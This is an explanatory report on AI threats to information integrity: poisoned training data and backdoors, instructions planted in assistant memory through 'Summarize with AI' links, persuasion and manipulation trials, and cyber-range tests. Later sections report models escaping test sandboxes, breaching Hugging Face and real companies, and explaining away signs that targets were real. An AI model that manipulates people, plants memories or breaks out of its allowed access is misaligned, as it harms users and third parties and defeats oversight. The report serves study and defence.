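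That is a lot of comments for a person to post, but not for a bot. Earlier research found that 250 documents were enough to plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, though changing a widely reported fact may take many more. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and that website owners require people to log in before posting.

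Labelling false text as false may not stop a model from believing it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers added notes to their training documents marking the contents as untrue. The notes weakened the models' belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on their belief in plausible ones.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Prompt injection, which hides instructions in what an assistant reads, works without any training of the model. Many assistants now remember things between conversations, such as how formal the user likes an email to be, so an injected instruction that gets into memory once can affect answers for months.

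Some companies already plant instructions in AI assistants for marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trustworthy source. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including some in health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

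Microsoft counted attempts but gave no figures for how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It also said that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

The best time to stop this is probably when the assistant saves the memory. It could ask the user first, or refuse to save anything that arrived in a link. Microsoft says it filters out known attack patterns and separates the user's instructions from outside content. It also lets users view and delete what Copilot remembers, but that only helps users who check.

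Suppose a voter clicks one of these buttons on a campaign group's website in August, and her assistant saves the group as a reliable source on local politics. In October she asks it to explain a ballot measure. The summary leans on the group's arguments, but it reads like any other answer and every sentence in it may be true, so she has no reason to report anything.

If a security team ever examined her account, it would find a memory she never meant to create, which would be an integrity violation under NIST's taxonomy of attacks. But the team might not connect the memory to a click two months earlier. Microsoft (2026) noted in June that attacks on memory are harder to investigate because they take effect outside their original context. Poisoned training data is even harder to investigate, because the harmful text may have come from a public web page that the developer collected a year before.

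How an organisation records the incident will depend on who notices it. Microsoft's security researchers listed it under three attack techniques: a malicious link, prompt injection and memory poisoning. None of these categories covers what users came to believe. If the voter had complained first, a support team would more likely have logged a biased answer and never checked the memory.

The OECD's public database of AI incidents lists the case as *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026). It is filed under "Robustness & digital security" and "Fairness", so somebody searching for misinformation could easily miss it. The entry's AI-generated summary says that over 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft found 31. The summary seems to have confused the number of companies with the number of prompts.

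### Does unauthorised access settle it?

Under one simple rule, an incident belongs to system security if somebody gained unauthorised access. The rule is attractive because investigators can often apply it without deciding what is true.

| Incident | Unauthorised access? | Does the rule sort it well? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the Trump campaign's papers | Yes | Yes, although editors still had to decide whether to publish |
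| The fake accuser in Texas | None known | Yes. Better-protected systems wouldn't have stopped the video |
| The simulated election hack of 2020 | Only to the voter records | Partly. Rebutting the rest also takes security expertise |
| A flood of traffic that takes down a results page | No | No. This is plainly a security failure |
| A planted assistant memory | Arguable | No |
| Comments written for a model to learn from | No | No |

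The rule also works for a breach that leaves the public better informed. In November 2026, hackers published data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, the American fugitive in Moscow behind the fake local newspapers. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, reports that the files confirm that a Russian think tank financed him and show how the operation worked. Breaking into his devices was a security incident, but it would be odd to call it an attack on what people believe.

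A test for unauthorized access misses some cases. A flood of traffic can block a website without anyone getting in, and a clerk who posts a false total may be authorized to log in. Asking instead whether anyone read, changed or blocked something without permission would catch the flood, but it would catch the clerk only if her permission to edit the page didn't cover posting false totals.

Asking whether the change was authorised, and not only the access, also helps with planted memories. A user clicks a company's button to get a summary, and the assistant also saves a lasting preference for the company. The company never logs in to the user's account, so there may be no unauthorised access. But the user agreed only to the summary, so the change to the memory was unauthorised.

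Neither version can deal with material that people publish lawfully in the hope that a model will train on it. Some researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing this. An open comment form invites anyone to post, and the developer chooses to collect the page. Nobody has tampered with the developer's files, but the model may learn the same thing as if somebody had.

Intent doesn't cleanly separate attacks on systems from attacks on belief either. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found across six studies that government control of the media already affects what models say, through their training data. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study, so they may have absorbed more of this material.

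Much of that material was presumably written for human readers, and its effect on models may be unintended. The effect matters most in languages with little other text to train on. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. A developer that assigned work by the access rule would not give this problem to its security team, so it would need to make someone else responsible for what goes into the training data.

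## How much can AI models change what people believe, and how is that tested?

Researchers test whether a chatbot changes what people believe by asking them for their opinions before and after they talk to it.

### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a higher minimum wage. They ask each participant to rate the policy from 0 to 100, then randomly assign people either to discuss it with a chatbot that argues for it or to do something unrelated, such as chat about travel. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again. If the final ratings average 60 in the first group and 51 in the second, the control group, the effect is 9 points.

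The control group matters because people's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the conversation should account for the gap between their answers. Some teams contact the participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the gap remains.

A 9-point effect on this scale is an average. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or a tenth of them may have moved by 90 while the rest stayed where they were, so the figure doesn't mean that 9 percent of people changed sides. Other researchers count how many people support the policy afterwards, and in their results a point is one person in a hundred. The two kinds of result aren't comparable, even though both are reported in points.

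### Trials of political persuasion

Most of the evidence on political persuasion comes from five large trials. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had models argue about hundreds of British political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in three national elections (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with campaign adverts (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

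Hackenburg also led two later trials. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign petitions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on all three of Hackenburg's trials.

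| Trial | Participants | Models and topics | Compared with | Effect straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 19 models, 707 issues | No persuasive conversation | 9 points on the scale for an average set-up |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 in the US, others in Canada and Poland | 12 models, election candidates | A chatbot for the rival candidate | 2–3 points on the scale in the US, up to 10 elsewhere |
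| Chen and colleagues, March 2026 | 19,145 | Seven models, immigration and the minimum wage | An unrelated video, and campaign adverts | 14–20 more people in 100 agreed, in the first of two experiments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, April 2026 | 14,779 | Several leading models, eight petitions | A chat on a neutral topic | 13 and 20 more people in 100 signed, in two experiments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | 6,923 | Six models, ten policies and a charity | A chat on a neutral topic, and human persuaders | 13 points on the scale, against 8 for elite debaters |

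The smallest effects came from the US presidential race. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that year's two papers, put them at 2–3 points. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris. Lin and colleagues found shifts of more than ten points on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The difference is probably due in part to how much most Americans had already heard about Trump by late 2024, which left them much less to learn from a chatbot.

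Even 2–3 points is a lot by the standards of political advertising, which according to Vargiu and Nai shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues compared a chat with a model to a short video by a human advocate in one experiment. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rates at state colleges was about 14 percentage points higher after the video and 20 points higher after the chat. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical chat the model wrote over 600 words and the participant had to answer. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from extra time with the voter, which a campaign would have to find a way to get.

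The trial against human experts handled this better because everyone used the same text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points, and random members of the public by 4.7.

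The models seem to have won by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas a model produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers then coached the debaters and made the models write short messages at human speed, and the models' lead fell from 4.1 points to zero. So the models may not argue any better than a champion debater when both write the same amount. This makes the result less worrying for face-to-face politics, but not for text chats, where nobody has a reason to slow the model down.

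### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Tailoring arguments to each voter, a common worry about AI, showed little or no clear benefit in two 2025 studies. In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the participants, including in some versions their age, party and ideology, and this never increased persuasion by more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas Hackenburg's team found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

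Instructions and training made more difference. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points when the researchers told them only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given the later one extra training.

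The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose each reply for a small open model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it without its developer's safeguards, so a developer that tests its own largest model before launch learns little about what others can do with small ones.

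### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

A chatbot could score highly in any of these trials by making honest arguments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people evidence and lets them weigh it. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts.

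The team, at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers assigned each of them to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal, such as selling the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
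- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same sort of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive or to invent misinformation.
- **Control:** participants read cards, which also favoured one option.

They then measured *propensity*, which is how often the model tries to manipulate, and *efficacy*, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, compared with those who read the cards. To measure propensity, another model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

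As expected, propensity was higher under explicit steering, where Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses, compared with 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. A model may therefore manipulate even when it has only a goal to reach. Efficacy followed a different pattern. The table shows how many of the people who began on the other side switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured.

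| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, the version that used manipulative tactics far more often was only slightly more effective, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A developer that only counted tactics would rate the non-explicit version as less than a third as worrying, even though it influenced participants about as much. Measuring only changed minds would miss that one version tried to frighten people much more often. The table supports Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that both the tactics and their effects need testing.

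Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The health results are a reason to be cautious about generalising. On health, the non-explicit model did slightly worse than the cards, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards made it dull on medical subjects. Participants rated it as repetitive and not very helpful. The health cards, which imitated customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive, which made them harder to outperform. Results from India differed from the British and American ones on nearly every measure. A company that tested its model only on British volunteers and political topics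 would therefore learn little about how well it might persuade people in India to buy supplements.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company uses these studies to check whether its models are approaching the threshold of manipulative capability at which its safety framework calls for extra safeguards.

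### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims with the help of an AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, which moved opinions by about 16 points, 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

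The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce dozens of facts may run out of true ones. In one arm of the trial, the researchers told a model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

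People can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot makes false claims. In the debater trial, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to how many of the claims were false. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This may be the most worrying result in any of the trials for information integrity, because it means a chatbot can mislead people without losing their trust.

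Errors can also be more common on one side. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stay factual, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that models may contain less information that supports those candidates. A right-wing campaign using such a chatbot would therefore spread more falsehoods than its rival, even if both campaigns instructed it to stay factual.

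Persuasion may not always require so many claims. Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to supply facts and found no benefit overall. It helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 persuaded only 11% of people with the instruction, compared with 20% without it. In the petition trial, the fact-heavy approach changed opinions the most but increased signing the least. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 21 for conversations that helped people plan when and how to act. Someone using a chatbot only to collect signatures therefore has less reason to have it make many doubtful claims.

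### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British trial kept 36 to 42 percent of the original shift, and American participants in the study by Lin and colleagues kept about a third.

The debater trial had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

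An average shift of two points, most of a year after one chat of about 14 minutes, is still surprising, especially since participants presumably read plenty of other things in between. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading or make it grow, although most people use chatbots repeatedly.

### Cheaper tests

Trials with people are slow. The four studies comparing models with human experts ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and developers released several new models in that time. A company that wants results before a launch has a strong reason to use a faster method.

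OpenAI ran several tests of how persuasive its models were until 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. In one test, its models replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them, and raters scored how persuasive these replies were compared with replies by people. The test compares models with humans cheaply, but raters can call an argument persuasive without changing their minds. It also doesn't measure how persuasive models are in a back-and-forth conversation.

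In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model played a con artist and tried to get money out of another model. In MakeMeSay, one model had to trick another into saying a secret word. Both tests involved conversation, but only between models. Success shows some skill at deception, but the tests can't measure how well that skill carries over to people.

Other tests measure only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues published in 2025, a model talks with a simulated user about a range of topics, some of them plainly harmful, and another model judges whether it attempted to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues describe a similar benchmark, PersuSafety, which checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks. Researchers can run tests like these on every new version of a model. Because the tests need no human subjects,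 they can also cover topics such as terrorist recruitment that no ethics board would allow in a trial.

Measuring willingness to persuade also reveals little about how models differ when all of them are willing. Chen and colleagues saw one refusal in thousands of conversations about immigration and wages, when Claude insisted on discussing both sides. A refusal test on those topics would have given all the models nearly the same score, but in the second experiment Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 19 people in 100 and Grok 4 persuaded 12.

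Simulated users are another weak point. Google DeepMind's researchers repeated their policy conversations with a model playing the participant. Under explicit steering, 64.5 percent of Gemini's responses were manipulative, more than twice the rate with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. They could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no human would read the result, which may explain part of the gap.

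The judge model that counted Gemini's tactics was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human reviewers only 57 percent of the time on a set of harder cases that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People had trouble with these cases too, and the experts agreed with the model slightly more than with ordinary reviewers. Whether a statement exaggerates a danger or gives fair warning is often a matter of opinion, so small differences in propensity between two models shouldn't be given much weight.

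### From a conversation to a vote share

Suppose two candidates compete for 5 million votes, and one campaign gets 5 percent of voters, or 250,000 people, to talk to its chatbot. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand's estimate that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention. At that rate, about 10,000 of the 250,000 would switch to the campaign's candidate.

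If the conversations take place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasts, about 3,333 of them still support that candidate on election day. If the other side then wins back half of those with its own chatbots, adverts or warnings, 1,667 votes remain, or 0.03 percent of the total. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap changes by about 3,300 votes, or 0.07 percentage points.

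In general:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × share who switch × share of the effect that lasts × share that opponents don't cancel

| | Weak case | Middle case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who talk to the chatbot | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Of those, how many switch | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| How much lasts until election day | One seventh | One third | All |
| How much opponents cancel | Half | Half | None |
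| Votes switched | About 140 | About 1,670 | 40,000 |
| Change in the gap | 0.006 points | 0.07 points | 1.6 points |

The weak case uses the ten-month follow-up, as if the campaign had started very early. The strong case assumes that a fifth of all voters talk to the chatbot just before they vote and that the rival does nothing.

The figures for exposure and for the opponents' response are guesses. The others come from experiments but probably overstate the chatbot's effect, because the calculation counts every reported change as a switch from the rival and assumes that people vote as they said they would. It also uses a decay rate measured for opinions on a scale, and actual switches may last longer or shorter. But Rand put the rate of changed intentions in Canada and Poland at one in ten, which would multiply every result by two and a half.

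*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a simple countermeasure, a warning that participants read before they talked to a persuasive model. One version also told them about that model's particular motives. As the title indicates, the warnings gave some protection. But only someone who knows that the chatbot has an agenda can give such a warning, and a covert operator won't.

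Exposure matters most in this calculation. A shift of 3,300 votes could decide a very close race, but to get it the campaign had to persuade a quarter of a million people to spend several minutes arguing with its software. Whoever controls an assistant that people already consult would not have to recruit them. Chen and colleagues warn about malicious actors gaining control of such systems. Ordinary system security would be the main protection against an intruder who rewrote a popular assistant's instructions, so in this case it would also protect information integrity.

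### Would it work outside a paid survey?

Unlike voters, participants in these trials are paid to read what the chatbot writes and don't see the rival messages that compete for attention during a campaign. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, which carries the publisher's press release.

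Participants in the 2025 trial seemed interested in the conversations, staying for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two with their full fee. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics. So some people would have such conversations outside a trial, but this doesn't show that many would have them with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg's teams say this kind of engagement may be hard to get outside a survey. The measured effects are therefore best read as effects on people who are already listening.

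Another doubt is whether participants meant what they said, since they might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted or agreed with the chatbot out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this makes it hard to explain an effect that is still there months later. Their reply is fair for the two points that lasted, but politeness may have accounted for some of the eleven points that faded.

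Trials that measure actions give better evidence. In the petition trial, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address to sign a real petition. Talking to a model raised the share who signed by up to 20 percentage points. At the end of the debater trial, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a model gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

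Across versions of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a conversation changed opinions and how much it increased signing. Opinions changed mostly among people who disagreed at first, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. A chatbot may therefore be more useful for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents, but most trials measure only conversion. Signing a petition and giving away pennies also take little effort, and no trial has checked how anyone voted. When the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

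### Is it persuasion or manipulation?

A chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate evidence does nothing wrong and may leave that person better informed, but the headline figures count this together with deception. Even Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because they can't tell whether a manipulative tactic or a good argument swayed a participant.

One way to distinguish helping people think from manipulating them is to compare how a model changes their views with how careful discussion does. In a deliberative poll, a group of citizens reads balanced material and discusses it before giving opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) has people talk to one of six models about one of 12 topics from earlier deliberative polls, then checks whether their views shift in the same direction as the citizens' did. If they do, the model's influence looks more like help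 with thinking. The comparison depends on accepting the poll as a good standard, and a model could also lead people to the same conclusion dishonestly.

Fact-checking the model's claims is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. In the debater trial, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Political advocacy by humans is often misleading too, so replacing it with a fairly accurate chatbot could be an improvement, but replacing it with one that made people trust 37 claims, ten of them false, would not be.

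The trials mostly ask about policies and candidates, and a statement like "the minimum wage should be $15" is neither true nor false. Someone can come to agree with it for good or bad reasons and give the same score out of 100. To find out whether chatbots damage information integrity, researchers would also have to ask factual questions before and after the conversation, such as how many people earn the minimum wage. They could then see whether the people whose opinions changed most had also learned more facts.

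## How is the ability to break into systems tested?

Tests of hacking ability usually have a clearer result than belief experiments, because the model either gets in or it doesn't, while belief experiments measure how far people's answers move on average. Testers use puzzles, software flaws and whole simulated networks, and the more realistic tests take longer to build.

### From puzzles to company networks

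The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of secret text, the "flag", on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A short program can check the answer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them. But these challenges are puzzles designed to have a solution. Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they are too simple to represent a real attack and rarely include realistic monitoring for intruders.

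Other tests use software flaws. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerability and requires it to write a complete exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives each model's score as a success rate with a margin of error. Finding a zero-day, which is a flaw that nobody knew about, is harder to do and harder to score. There is no answer key, so an expert may have to confirm that the flaw is new and serious.

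The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model succeeds if it takes over the network, but testers can also count the steps it completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A pass-or-fail score would exaggerate this difference.

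### The Zero Energy result

The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a route for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

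The models started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, to succeed, a model had to recover the scrambled form, or "hash", of one administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the research department.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
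|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Luck is an unlikely explanation for 12 straight successes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took nearly three times as long.

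Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which OpenAI applies in public use. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited hacking help. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they effectively started with a foothold. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

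The range had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. An alert security team might therefore have stopped some of the Zero Energy runs.

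AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve a model's performance. The results are a reasonable minimum for what the models can do in this range, but not for their success against a company with defenders, which nobody has measured.

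AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

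Zero Energy is relevant to the second of these, and AISI's conclusion seems right if the network counts as hardened. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into "fully hardened targets", so AISI and Irregular probably use "hardened" differently.

### When models under test reached real systems

A simulated network can differ from a real one in ways its builders didn't notice. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real systems during security tests, which provided unplanned evidence on this point.

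In the most serious case that a developer has described in detail, made public in July, OpenAI's models used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's technical account, that the models ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also breached OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

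Anthropic then searched its own test records and disclosed three intrusions by Claude models, and later a fourth. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them in July.

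Anthropic first described these cases as mainly operational failures, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. This makes the models' behaviour more worrying but doesn't change what the cases show about their ability to break in.

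Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which AISI reported in August. During one of AISI's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

The ability measured in tests carries over to real systems, at least to weak ones. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the year's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Those cases confirm the results of the easier tests more than those of Zero Energy. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of advanced ability because it required a new flaw. The cases don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter.

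### A comparison with belief experiments

| | Tests of intrusion | Experiments on belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Can software check success?** | Usually, by comparing a flag or a password hash | Rarely, because most rely on what participants say they think |
| **Human subjects** | None | Often thousands |
| **Cost** | High to build, then low for each run | Researchers must recruit and pay people for each study |
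| **Repeatability** | Testers can reset the network and run it again | New participants, who may have seen different news |
| **Baseline** | The attacker has no access at the start | A control group, because opinions can change anyway |
| **Link to real harm** | Short: the model gained access that an attacker could use | Long: a changed answer may fade or never affect a vote |

An automatic check can be too simple to show how a model got in. In Zero Energy, a correct hash counted as success whether the model had beaten the network's defences or exploited the misconfigured router. Testers have to read the records of each run to find out which it did.

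Tests without human subjects also leave out phishing, a common kind of attack and the main subject of the October alert from the FBI and CISA. Zero Energy has no real users for a model to phish. To measure how well a model can phish, researchers would have to run an experiment on people's beliefs, testing whether the model can deceive them.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. Once it was built, 12 runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. Runs on easier ranges can be far cheaper. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated the cost of a long test on a range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model.

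Belief experiments need many participants because people differ so much. Suppose individual ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, meaning that they typically fall about that far from the average. Researchers would then need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point shift. AISI needed only 12 runs because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

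If the next model also succeeds in every run of Zero Energy, the test can show improvement only in speed and cost. Experiments on whether chatbots change people's beliefs don't reach their maximum score so quickly, since no chatbot comes close to persuading everyone.

Comparing models with people is difficult in both kinds of test. AISI has estimated how long The Last Ones would take a person. For Zero Energy, the popular comparison is five hours against five months, but Thesis9 points out that a model took five hours to break into the network, while people took five months to build it. Belief researchers have made better comparisons by testing models and human experts on the same task.

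### Why a threshold is easier to write for intrusion

A developer could write a test for intrusion in one sentence, such as "The model reaches the threshold if it recovers the administrator's password hash without human help in any of 12 runs." Two testers with the same network would nearly always agree on whether that had happened.

Suppose the developer sets the line for persuasion at moving opinions by five points. Whether a model crossed it would depend on when the researchers measured opinions, since the models in the debater trial would have crossed it straight after the conversations but not ten months later. It would also depend on the topic, as Google DeepMind's results on finance and health showed. And a model could cross the line with honest arguments, which is no reason to restrict it.

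A developer can settle these questions by specifying the topic, the country, the comparison and the date of the follow-up. The line would then be just as clear, but people could reasonably object to where it was drawn. They would have less reason to object to a line based on the theft of an administrator's password, because that is already close to the harm.

Even for intrusion, where the test can be clear, the threshold depends partly on judgement. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" uses words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel", which somebody has to interpret. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, a judgement based on several pieces of evidence rather than one test score.

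### Is the risk that is easier to measure the greater one?

Intrusion succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, while the shifts of opinion were small and faded. Intrusion may be the greater danger, but having clearer results doesn't make it so.

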